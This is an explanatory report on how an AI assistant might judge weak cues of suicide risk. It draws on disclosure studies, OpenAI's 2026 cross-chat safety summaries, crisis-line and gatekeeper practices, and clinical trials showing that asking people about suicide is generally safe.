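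The error grows with the number of cues. Suppose that over three weeks a user mentions poor sleep, then dropping a course, then not replying to friends. If each remark had a ratio of 10 and an assistant multiplied all three, a chance of 1 in 1,000 would become 50%. But glandular fever or a new baby could explain all three remarks, since an exhausted person might well drop a course and stop replying to friends. Depression could also explain them, so the pattern still deserves attention, but three remarks with one likely cause are closer to one strong cue than to three separate ones.

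An innocent explanation can also weaken evidence that seemed strong. If the user mentions that their new kitten scratched their arms, the marks are about as likely whether or not the user is at risk, so their likelihood ratio drops towards 1. The kitten doesn't explain the bleak remark, so the ratio for that remark stays the same.

None of the ratios here comes from measurements of chatbot users, so a risk estimate of 4.8% would be falsely precise. The calculation is more useful for catching large errors, such as treating one ambiguous photo as near-certain evidence or counting the same fact three times. Rough categories like "unlikely", "possible" and "probable" are about as precise as the evidence allows.

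### Why silence and denial reassure so little

When a user doesn't mention suicidal thoughts, that silence usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the estimate of risk. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 later died by suicide. In the studies outside psychiatric care, which drew on groups such as primary care patients, soldiers and prisoners, nearly 80% of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts.

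In those settings, pooled sensitivity was 22% and pooled specificity was 96%. So about 78% of the people who later died had expressed no suicidal thoughts, compared with 96% of those who did not die, a ratio of roughly 0.8. If silence were equally weak evidence about present danger, it would lower a 33% estimate only to 29%.

That calculation is rough because sensitivity varied from 0% to 97% across the 71 studies, and the researchers could not fully explain why. More importantly, many studies followed people for years after the initial assessment. Suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, and McHugh and colleagues think that many people who expressed none at the assessment and later died probably developed them closer to their death. The figure of nearly 80% therefore doesn't mean that four in five were hiding suicidal thoughts when asked.

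Expressing suicidal thoughts was not a good predictor of death either. In the non-psychiatric groups, only 0.3% of the people who expressed them died by suicide during the follow-up. Most of the other 99.7% were presumably still having a hard time, and someone can need support without being about to die, so an assistant shouldn't treat that number as a rate of false alarms.

*Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) measures concealment more directly, using a Dutch survey of 14,322 adults. Of these, 719 people (5%) reported having seriously thought about ending their life in the past year, and 48% of those 719 had not discussed it with anyone. The survey could count only people who were willing to report such thoughts. Another 298 declined to answer the question, and only 39% of those invited took part. Respondents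 were 60 years old on average, so the result may not apply to the younger people who use chatbots most.

The people who kept quiet tended to have fewer social contacts, but were less likely to have frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress. Silence is therefore slight evidence that a problem is less severe, but almost no evidence that there isn't one.

The Dutch figure is close to the international one. In *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 studies with just over a million participants and found that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone, though a new study could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. The share was lower among people who had died by suicide and higher in writing online than in speech. The online result might be encouraging for a chatbot, but studies of online posts may simply attract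 people who are willing to post. In *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, Hallford puts the share at only 38% for thoughts within the past month. He also notes that people may give an indirect question a socially acceptable answer. "Yeah, not bad" is a normal reply to "How are you doing?" and is weak evidence about risk.

A denial in answer to a direct question should count for more. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, studied a children's hospital that asks every emergency patient or inpatient aged ten or over a few suicide screening questions, without a parent listening. Earlier research found that these questions had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%. At those rates, answering no to every question would divide the odds of risk by almost 30. But a validation study can only count risk that another assessment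 detects, so a young person who hides it from everyone will not appear as a miss.

Ros and colleagues measured some of the inconsistency by looking at patients who had reported a suicide attempt and later answered the same questions again. This happened about 500 times, and on 140 of those occasions the patient said they had never made an attempt.

In 26 of the 140 cases, the earlier yes was wrong, for example because the patient had made plans but no attempt, or because someone had recorded the answer incorrectly. In 40 more, staff assessed the patient despite the denial, often because they knew the history. In the remaining 74, staff did no assessment after the denial. Some of those denials may also have been true, because in nearly half of the 74 cases staff had documented no assessment to confirm the first yes.

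The reason for the visit seems to matter. Among the 74, 62% of the first visits were for a medical problem, compared with 93% of the visits at which the patient denied the attempt. Someone who comes in with a broken arm may see no reason to reopen an old subject, or may just want to go home. A user choosing a watch strap is in a similar position. If they answer a check-in with "I'm fine, it was the cat", the assistant learns something, but less than it would from the same answer in a conversation about how they were coping.

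But a denial does carry some information, and a student survey provides some evidence of this. *Beyond Suicidal Ideation* (Baldini, Gnazzo and colleagues, 2026) analysed anonymous answers from 814 American undergraduates and identified 243 who scored high on depression, poor sleep and impulsivity together. Of these, 96 (11.8% of the whole sample) reported no suicidal thoughts in the past three months. The researchers call this group "invisible" and argue that screening based on suicidal thoughts overlooks it.

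Yet the invisible group averaged 9.6 on a scale measuring the sense of being a burden to others, compared with 7.2 for students with few symptoms and 19.6 for those who had the same symptoms and reported suicidal thoughts. If most of the invisible group had been concealing such thoughts, they would probably have scored closer to the last group, unless they were playing down everything. The study also didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show who later came to harm. And 70% of the sample reportedly scored at or below the median on all three measures, which is odd because usually only about half a sample does so on even one. The safest reading is that a student can be badly distressed without being suicidal, and may deserve a kind word because of that distress alone.

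### Carrying evidence from one chat to the next

If an assistant ended yesterday's conversation estimating a 33% chance that the user was at risk, it normally starts again from the base rate when the user asks about a strap in a new chat today. With the safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026, it can start from roughly 33% instead.

So far the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They should work best when a user gives a clear warning in one chat and makes an innocent-looking request in another. They may not help a user whose remarks about sleep, study and friends were each too mild to justify a summary. Mental health professionals advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it, but OpenAI doesn't publish the resulting rules.

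The company describes the notes as factual, which is the right design for combining evidence. If a note recorded a conclusion, such as that the user was probably suicidal, the model might count that conclusion as new evidence in addition to the remarks it was based on, and so count those remarks twice. A note that the user said on Tuesday that they saw no point in making plans lets the next model reassess the remark and account for any changes since.

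In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good, but an average doesn't show how serious the errors are. Most summaries might contain a trivial slip, or, if the scale starts at 1, about one in six could be entirely wrong and the rest perfect. An error in a summary is also worse than an ordinary one because it carries over into later conversations, where the user can't see why the assistant is being careful.

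OpenAI also tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a starting point. An improvement of 39% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 28%, which would still leave most users in the test without one, or from 70% to 97%, which would nearly solve the problem. It could also mean a rise of 39 percentage points, for example from 50% to 89%. OpenAI has been more forthcoming before. It published baseline evaluations comparing versions of the model alongside its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

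Because no rate can exceed 100%, the reported improvements limit how high the earlier rates could have been. If the 39% is a relative improvement, the earlier rate was at most 72%, and if it means percentage points, at most 61%. Either way, before the update ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in more than a quarter of the suicide and self-harm tests that ran across several chats. By the same reasoning, it failed in at least a third of the tests within one long chat. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these are not failure rates for everyday use.

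The tests also provide little evidence about false alarms, because every conversation in them was built to resemble real danger. For ordinary chats, OpenAI reports that responses were broadly comparable in quality with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference. But most ordinary chats are with people who would never have a summary. The harder case is someone who had a terrible week in March, has recovered, and in April asks how to find a new home for their dog.

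## How crisis lines and trained volunteers treat hints

An assistant can't question everyone who uses it, so it has to judge from weak cues whom to ask. Crisis lines largely avoid that problem with a rule to ask every caller about suicide, even those who haven't hinted at it. The main American service, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, is a network of local centres that people can call, text or message online. It replaced a ten-digit number in July 2022 and had received more than 23 million contacts by July 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

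### What a 988 counsellor does

Suppose a caller talks about losing their job and doesn't mention suicide. Under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) and its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, the call should go roughly like this:

1. The counsellor listens and tries to build a connection.
2. Within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation, the counsellor asks whether the caller has thought about suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything today to harm themselves.
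3. If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, intent to act, capability to act, and "buffers" such as close relationships and reasons for living.
4. If the caller has harmed themselves today, the counsellor finds out whether a suicide attempt is in progress, because that has to come before anything else.
5. The two of them make a plan for staying safe, and the counsellor offers follow-up contact if the caller needs it.

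If the caller answers no to both questions, the policy requires no further assessment and the conversation can return to the job. Counsellors can choose their own words as long as they get the same information. The first question covers several days because someone who isn't ready to talk about today may be able to start with thoughts from earlier days.

Hints still matter once the assessment begins. In *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers*, Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) explain the reasoning behind an earlier version of these rules, which counts feeling like a burden and feeling trapped as contributors to suicidal desire. So many distressed people have this desire that it is a poor guide to immediate danger on its own, and concern should rise when intent or capability accompanies it. If a caller says their family would have it easier without them,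 the counsellor has reason to ask more but not yet to treat the call as an emergency. This scheme comes from research on suicidal people in general. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) knew of no study that had tested how much each factor contributes to imminent risk.

### Samaritans and Crisis Text Line

Samaritans, a volunteer helpline in the UK and Ireland, also had a policy of asking about suicidal feelings at every contact when *Callers' Experiences of Contacting a National Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Coveney, Pollock and colleagues, 2012) surveyed its users. Samaritans' style is less structured than 988's. A Samaritans volunteer writing for the health company Bupa explains that when a caller says something like "I can't go on", the volunteer gradually explores what the caller means, with no time limit, in the hope that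 trust will lead to a fuller answer. According to Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan*, volunteers do not make decisions for callers and will support the decisions callers make.

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, works entirely in writing, which makes it the closest of these services to a chatbot. Its counsellors can't hear distress in a texter's voice, and *Asking the Hard Questions Doesn't Have To Be Scary*, a Good Good Good article that presents the service's own data, reports that some texters with thoughts of death show little or no detectable sign of them. The service therefore asks about such thoughts in every conversation. The article also reports that texters find it easier to answer a direct question than to raise the subject, and that 67% are sharing something they have never told anyone.

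According to Crisis Text Line (2020), software first sorts the queue so that texters who indicate a high risk reach a counsellor within 25 seconds on average. The counsellor learns about the problem and then asks about thoughts of suicide. If the texter says yes, the counsellor asks whether they have a plan, the means to carry it out, and a time frame of 24 to 48 hours. The software therefore uses hints only to set the order of the queue, and a texter whose hints it misses waits longer but is still asked about suicidal thoughts.

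In Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021), a staff member at the service explains that counsellors establish rapport before asking about suicide, and tell texters that everyone gets these questions so that nobody feels singled out. In the suggested wording, the counsellor thanks the texter for describing their stress, says they want to make sure the texter is safe, and asks plainly about thoughts of ending their life.

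### Two ways of training laypeople

A gatekeeper is a layperson trained to notice warning signs, ask people about suicide and refer them to help. Unlike a crisis counsellor, a gatekeeper usually meets people who haven't asked for help, so the training has to cover what counts as a hint.

QPR stands for question, persuade and refer. The trainee asks about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and connects them with it. Newport Healthcare's *Suicide Prevention as a Shared Initiative* interviews a doctor who has taught it to construction workers, youth groups and sports coaches, none of whom needed a medical background. As Hendricks, in *QPR Ask a Question Save a Life*, explains, QPR recognises four kinds of clue:

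- direct verbal clues, such as saying outright that one is having suicidal thoughts
- indirect verbal clues, such as wishing to go to sleep and not wake up
- behavioural clues, such as giving away prized possessions
- situational clues, meaning events such as a bereavement, a serious diagnosis or the prospect of financial ruin

A situational clue can be present without any sign of distress. In OpenAI's rope example, the job loss alone would give a QPR trainee enough reason to ask about suicide.

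QPR offers both direct and indirect questions. The handout *Talk Saves Lives* (2022) suggests "You look pretty miserable; I wonder if you're thinking about suicide?", which says what the speaker noticed before asking. It warns against "You're not thinking of killing yourself, are you?", presumably because that pushes the person towards saying no. Hendricks recommends finding somewhere private first, and gives "Have you been unhappy lately?" as a less direct approach. That question is easier to ask, but a yes doesn't show whether the person is thinking about suicide.

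The other model, Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), is a two-day workshop that teaches people to connect with, understand and assist someone who may be at risk. More than a million people had taken it by 2013, according to *Evidence in Support of the ASIST 11 Program* (2013), from LivingWorks, the company that distributes the workshop. In ASIST, hints are "invitations" to ask about suicide. The Canadian Mental Health Association uses the same term in a tip sheet (CMHA, 2016) and applies it broadly, to saying that everything is just so hard, not replying to messages, being unwilling to make plans, and any kind of loss. Someone who notices an invitation can ask openly and directly about suicide.

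By that standard, the user who dropped a course and stopped answering friends has issued an invitation. Calling it that is kind, because it treats the question as something the person may welcome. But it also assumes a lot about what they want, and someone who photographed their wrist to show a watch strap may not have meant to invite anything.

The broad lists of warning signs make more sense for people who know each other. A coach who sees a player withdraw can compare this with how the player usually behaves, and if the worry is mistaken, asking leads only to an awkward conversation.

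### How often helpers really ask

Crisis lines have found it hard to follow their own rule. In the early 2000s, Mishara and colleagues had researchers listen silently to 2,611 calls at 14 American centres. Their paper, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), concludes that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk. Joiner and colleagues report that in 723 (51%) of 1,431 of these calls, the helper did not ask about suicide. In another 159, helpers knew that the caller was considering suicide and had settled on a method, but they asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

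Silent monitoring is a strong design for this question because it doesn't depend on what helpers remember or want to admit, but it can't show what the unasked callers would have answered. Joiner and colleagues describe a separate study that gives some idea. Researchers contacted 801 people whom eight crisis centres had classed as in crisis but not suicidal, and 52 of them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. The centres had not assessed the risk for any of those 52.

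However, 27 of the 52 said they had told the helper about their suicidal thoughts. If they remembered correctly, about half of these misses happened after the caller had stated the risk outright. The other 25, or 3% of those interviewed, had the thoughts but didn't mention them. Callers who reported suicidal thoughts were more distressed than the others, so a helper who asked only the most distressed callers about suicide would have found some of them.

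Samaritans had a similar gap. In the survey by Coveney and colleagues, 59% of respondents said the volunteer had asked about suicidal feelings at their last contact. The share was about 70% for most ways of getting in touch but only 50% for email. The 1,309 respondents chose to take part and relied on memory, so the figure is less reliable than Mishara's. Both figures suggest that helpers who are told to ask everyone may ask only half to two thirds of callers. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, a survey of counsellors at a telephone service with no such rule, 26% said they never asked specifically about suicide or asked only if the caller brought it up.

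Software could follow a rule like this more consistently than tired volunteers do, but that helps only if the rule is good for the people it applies to.

### Whether training helps

The best test of ASIST took place inside the Lifeline network. In 2008 and 2009, Gould, Cross and colleagues randomly assigned 17 centres to receive the training at different times, using the centres still waiting as the comparison group. Monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people. According to LivingWorks (2013), the counsellors did not know that monitors were listening, and the monitors did not know which training a counsellor had received.

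Callers were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of calls with ASIST-trained counsellors. The counsellors' behaviour changed little overall, and the training did not make their risk assessments more thorough. But according to LivingWorks (2016), the trained counsellors did differ in exploring callers' reasons for living, bringing out their ambivalence about dying, and getting them to name friends or relatives who could help.

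This is good evidence that ASIST improves a conversation with someone who is suicidal. It provides very little evidence about hints. Every caller in the analysis was suicidal, so the study could not measure whether trained counsellors were better at recognising suicidal callers. It also measured how callers seemed at the end of the call, not what happened to them later.

The evidence on laypeople is weaker. In interviews for *Cross-site Evaluation of the Garrett Lee Smith*, held two months after ASIST workshops, about two thirds of trainees said they had learned the warning signs and half said they had learned the intervention model. These answers don't show whether trainees acted on what they learned. In *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, Quinnett (2012) presents QPR as a way of finding new cases but acknowledges that theory-driven research on gatekeeper training and its effectiveness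 was limited. More recent reviewers still call such training promising but want rigorous research on whether it reduces suicide deaths.

Recent studies of crisis lines are more encouraging, though they evaluate the whole service. Gould's group interviewed 437 callers for a 2025 study, and 88% said their call had stopped them from killing themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025). In the older research that Joiner and colleagues describe, only 11.6% of suicidal callers said the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves, but they were answering an open question about what had helped. The two percentages are hard to compare because many people will agree with a statement they wouldn't have volunteered.

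The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Some callers might have improved anyway, since people tend to call at their worst moment. A 2026 study reported in PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* examined deaths, which matter more than distress after a call. But it cannot isolate the effect of asking every caller about suicide, because the new number also made help easier to reach.

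### Active rescue

A helper who asks everyone may get an answer they feel obliged to act on. Under 988's policy, a person is at imminent risk if staff believe they are likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. The counsellor must first seek the caller's cooperation and use the least invasive option that will keep them safe. If the caller can't or won't act to stay safe, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services even without consent. A supervisor reviews every such dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

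Gould and colleagues studied reports that 132 helpers at eight centres wrote after 491 calls in 2012 that they had judged to involve imminent risk. On 24.6% of those calls, the helper sent emergency services without the caller's agreement. On another 19.1%, the caller agreed to emergency services. On 39.1%, the danger fell enough during the call that nobody needed to send them. These figures cover only the most serious calls, so the rate of sending emergency services across all calls would be far lower.

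Crisis Text Line reports that 0.82% of all its conversations end in a rescue, or about 28 rescues a day in 2020. But it also reports on the same page that about 1% of conversations reach imminent risk and that 40% of those end in a rescue, which would be about 0.4% of all conversations. Either way, the service sends emergency help in fewer than one conversation in a hundred.

Samaritans is more reluctant to send help. It may call an ambulance if a caller seems incapable of making rational decisions, and it has stricter safeguarding rules for people under 18. Samaritans tells callers that they decide what to share, and volunteers can't see a caller's number, so they can send help only if the caller has given identifying details.

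Some Americans avoid helplines because they fear involuntary rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz report that this is a particular worry for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. *The Problem With 988* (2024), an advocacy report by Trans Lifeline, calls for an end to interventions without consent and argues that 988 has made them systematic. Gould and colleagues explain that 988's own policy also treats involuntary rescue as a last resort, partly because it can traumatise people and deter them from seeking help again. 988 dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised its policy in December 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that little had changed in practice.

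People who have been through hospital care give similar evidence. For *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, panels of professionals, carers and people with lived experience rated advice for laypeople. Professionals and carers strongly supported seeking professional help while a person is suicidal, but those with lived experience did not. Some wrote that their hospital care had been punitive, with physical restraints and unkind staff.

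Crisis lines can also do too little when a caller is in danger. Before the Lifeline had a policy on imminent risk, Mishara's team listened in on 33 calls made during a suicide attempt. Helpers were known to have sent emergency services in 6, and in 8 the caller changed their mind. The other 19 ended with no visible reduction in the danger.

### What carries over to an assistant

988 says it asks everyone about suicide because they have contacted a service whose mission is suicide prevention, which isn't true of someone asking an AI assistant to help choose a watch strap. Being suicidal is also far more common among crisis line callers than among AI assistant users. Gould and colleagues put the share of suicidal callers at about a quarter, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, although the two figures measure different things.

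A crisis line counsellor can truthfully reassure texters that everyone is asked about suicide. An assistant that asks because of marks on a user's forearm can't truthfully say this, because it has singled that user out. About a quarter of Samaritans users' reactions to the question were embarrassment or surprise, even though they had contacted a suicide prevention charity. Someone using an assistant to shop would probably be more surprised. Whether the question does any lasting harm is a matter for clinical studies.

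The Nightline Association, which supports student listening services, may offer a better precedent. It recommends asking callers whether they are feeling suicidal to clarify an ambiguous situation. The rule applies only when something is unclear, so an assistant could ask the question in an ambiguous chat about watch straps without having to ask it in every chat.

Crisis Text Line works without voice, so an assistant's lack of one is less of an obstacle than it seems. It is harder for an assistant to replace what a text counsellor does after someone confirms that they are thinking about suicide. The counsellor has a supervisor to consult and keeps writing to the person while emergency services are on their way. An assistant can keep answering as long as the user keeps typing, but if the user closes the window, it usually has no way to find out what happened.

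Gatekeepers are closer to an assistant's position, because they also deal with people who came for something else. In consultations before Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, one participant asked whether chatbots might be "gatekeeper-equivalents" that ask questions and direct people to care without being emergency services themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz report this as a provocative question, not a recommendation. The idea appeals mostly because chatbots could reach people whom other services miss. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some of them already talk to a chatbot.

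One objection is that the gatekeeper's list of hints is too broad for a system with hundreds of millions of users. QPR counts redundancy, a death and a new diagnosis as situational clues. A coach might meet a few such cases in a season, but people ask chatbots about redundancy pay, funerals and diagnoses constantly. An assistant that asked about suicide every time would raise a very large number of false alarms, and users might learn to ignore the question. The list could still serve as a reminder of what to weigh alongside other cues.

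Another problem is that the evidence for gatekeeper training is thin. It was never clear how much of the benefit, if any, came from the questions and how much from having a teacher or friend ask them. A chatbot could ask exactly the same questions and still lack whatever made them work. It would also lack some of the protections around a clinician's questions. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care with enforceable legal limits, while users who confide in a chatbot often don't know how long the company will keep their words or how it will use them.

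The referral may be the weakest part of an assistant's response. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider connects the person directly to further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. They ask whether a chatbot can provide one. A friend can sit beside someone while they make the call, but an assistant can usually offer only a phone number, which the user may have avoided calling for years because they were afraid of who might come to their home.

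## What clinical studies found when people were asked about suicide

Some doctors avoid asking about suicide because they think the question could put the idea in a patient's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 103 English general practitioners in which a third believed this. Several cancer clinicians interviewed for *Practitioners’ perspective* also feared that asking could trigger suicidal thoughts, though one of them had rejected that idea on a questionnaire.

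Researchers have randomly assigned people to be asked or not asked about suicide, to test the fear that the question can prompt suicidal thoughts. If it did, an assistant would have a strong reason not to mention marks on a user's arm.

### Whether the question plants the idea

In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 students in six New York high schools two surveys, two days apart. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by care itself.) They randomised whole classes, so that the first survey included questions about suicide for only about half the students.

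Right after the first survey, the average distress score was 5.5 among students who had seen the suicide questions and 5.1 among those who hadn't. Two days later, the scores were 4.3 and 3.9. These gaps are tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual scores, which was about 10. In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions in the first survey reported suicidal ideation, compared with 3.9% of those who hadn't, a difference that chance could easily produce.

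Depressed students who had seen the questions were less distressed than depressed students who hadn't. Students with a past suicide attempt were also less suicidal if they had seen the questions. Both results are encouraging, but researchers who compare several subgroups on several outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance.

The trial also couldn't rule out a small harm. A rough calculation from its figures puts the true effect on suicidal ideation between a decrease of one percentage point and an increase of two and a half, and allowing for randomisation by class widens that range a little. The trial would have detected a large effect but might have missed an effect on one student in a hundred. Because the second survey asked everyone about suicidal ideation, there was no unasked group to compare after two days.

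*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) reports a British trial that randomly assigned 443 adults with signs of depression at four general practices to questions about either suicidal ideation or health and lifestyle. Ten to fourteen days later, the odds of feeling that life was not worth living were 0.88 times as high in the group asked about suicide as in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18). This result is consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Among those asked about suicide, the share who had thought about taking their own life fell from 22.3% to 14.6% in two weeks, but the other group had no matching first measurement, and some people would have recovered anyway.

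Reviews of the wider literature agree that asking about suicide is safe, but they tend to overstate the benefit. Dazzi and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation in any of 13 papers, and suggest that talking about suicide may reduce it. But several of those papers tested much more than asking a question, including telephone counselling, calls to people who had recently attempted suicide, and a school education programme. The review also reports the drop in distress from the New York trial as if it applied to all the students, when it applied only to the depressed ones.

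DeCou and Schumann pooled 13 articles in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) and found no significant harm from asking people about suicide. They conclude that this supports universal screening, in which clinicians ask every patient. The case for screening also depends on whether it helps patients, which they did not test.

The most favourable numbers come from *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018). Across 18 studies, suicidal ideation fell by 0.13 standard deviations after people encountered suicide-related questions or material, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. The fall in ideation was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Because it is a before-and-after change, some of it may be ordinary recovery.

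Most of this research concerns suicide, but the marks on the watch-strap user's arm might point to self-injury without suicidal intent. *What's the harm in asking?* covers both. It pooled eight studies comparing people who had been asked with people who hadn't, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. It recommends more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion.

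### People who react badly

Harris and Goh's randomised trial of 259 participants, *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, compared a suicide assessment that included intensive questions about death with a questionnaire on quality of life. Average mood did not differ between the groups, but 24% of participants had a clear negative reaction and 20% a clear positive one. The suicide questions may not have caused the negative reactions, since depressed participants' good mood declined in both groups. Depressive symptoms and how much support people felt from their family predicted a negative reaction, but being suicidal did not.

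Dazzi and colleagues also report mixed results among 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. The women's suicidality rose in 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell in 17.5%. In another set of interviews, with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidality, 57% felt better by the end and 22% felt worse. Most of those who felt worse said the interview had reminded them of past or present difficulties or brought up shame, and several expected the feeling to pass.

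*Understanding factors that could influence feasibility and acceptability of brief CAT* is a study of a talking therapy for adults who self-harm. One person interviewed for it said the assessment questions "set me off a little bit" because they were so close to what the person was going through. Some participants wanted more support after the first and longest assessment.

*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi's review, argues that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will decide on suicide after answering questions about it. That is true, but nobody can rule out suicide for a person who was never asked, either. Whoever asks should therefore watch for a bad reaction. This is harder for an AI assistant than for a clinician, because the assistant can't see the person's face and has only their next message, if they send one.

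### How the ASQ and the Columbia scale work

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ, is the short set of questions used at the children's hospital that Ros and colleagues studied. Cotter, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, set out how it works. A nurse asks four yes-or-no questions:

1. whether the patient has wished to be dead in the past few weeks
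2. whether, in the same period, they have felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead
3. whether they have had thoughts about killing themselves in the past week
4. whether they have ever tried to kill themselves

A yes to any of the first four ASQ questions leads to a fifth, which asks whether the person is having suicidal thoughts right now. A yes to the fifth counts as imminent risk, and a no as potential risk. The fourth question covers suicide attempts at any point in life, so someone who attempted suicide thirty years ago and has been well since will also screen positive. The ASQ identifies people who need a proper conversation, but it gives little information about how much danger they are in.

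The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale grades the danger more finely, with five levels of suicidal ideation: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a method, some intention to act, and an intention to act with a specific plan. The full version also covers how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what holds the person back, and the reasons behind them. A separate part on behaviour distinguishes an actual attempt from one that somebody else interrupted, one that the person abandoned, and preparations for one.

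A user might tell an assistant, without being asked, that their family would have it easier without them. That remark is close to the second ASQ question, and in a hospital, a yes to that question is enough on its own to require a follow-up.

### Whether screening helps people

Asking patients about suicide can be safe without helping them. ED-SAFE is the main American attempt to find out what asking achieves in emergency departments. *Detecting and Intervening on Suicidality in Emergency Departments*, by Boudreaux, Camargo and Miller, describes the study's two aims as developing universal screening and testing telephone follow-up for patients at risk.

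*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,376 adults at eight hospitals who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit. The hospitals first gave their usual care, then began screening every patient, and finally added follow-up. The follow-up consisted of a second assessment by the emergency doctor, a written safety plan, and up to seven phone calls of 10 to 20 minutes over the next year. Advisors, most of them psychologists, could also call a relative or friend whom the patient had named.

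| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening plus follow-up | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference, but the study can't quite show that asking is useless without follow-up, because in all three phases the researchers enrolled only patients whom staff had already identified as at risk. Screening did detect more people at risk, and Miller and colleagues point out that a larger study of the whole population might find a benefit for those whose risk nobody would otherwise notice. These people have the most to gain from screening, and they are also the ones an assistant would most want to reach.

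If the whole difference was due to the follow-up, it prevented roughly one person in 22 from attempting suicide. But the phases ran one after another, so something else that changed between them could explain some of the difference. A simple comparison of the time to a first attempt gave a P value of 0.08, and adjusting for differences between the patients brought it to 0.03. Only 61% of patients in the last phase completed even one of the follow-up calls. All of them received messages or letters, though, and Miller and colleagues think these expressions of concern may have helped by themselves. Researchers phoned patients in every phase to assess their risk, and connected them to a hotline if necessary, which may have reduced attempts in the comparison groups too.

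This kind of follow-up is expensive, and *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the ED-SAFE programme as hard to sustain without research support. A briefer programme may not work. *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment* reports a trial of 159 adolescents who had screened positive during an emergency visit for a non-psychiatric problem. Those given a short intervention to encourage treatment were no more likely to have started it two months later than those given enhanced usual care, and they had no less suicidal ideation at two or six months.

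### What the Task Force concluded

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, reviews whether preventive care helps people who have no obvious symptoms. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening all adults for depression but finds the evidence insufficient to judge the benefits and harms of screening them for suicide risk. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* recommends depression screening from age 12 to 18 but also finds insufficient evidence to judge suicide risk screening in children and adolescents.

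For adults, the panel found only one randomised trial of suicide screening, the one with 443 general practice patients. It notes that the screened group had higher (worse) average scores on two of three measures of suicidal ideation, though not significantly. The trial's main result slightly favoured the screened group, but both findings are weak evidence.

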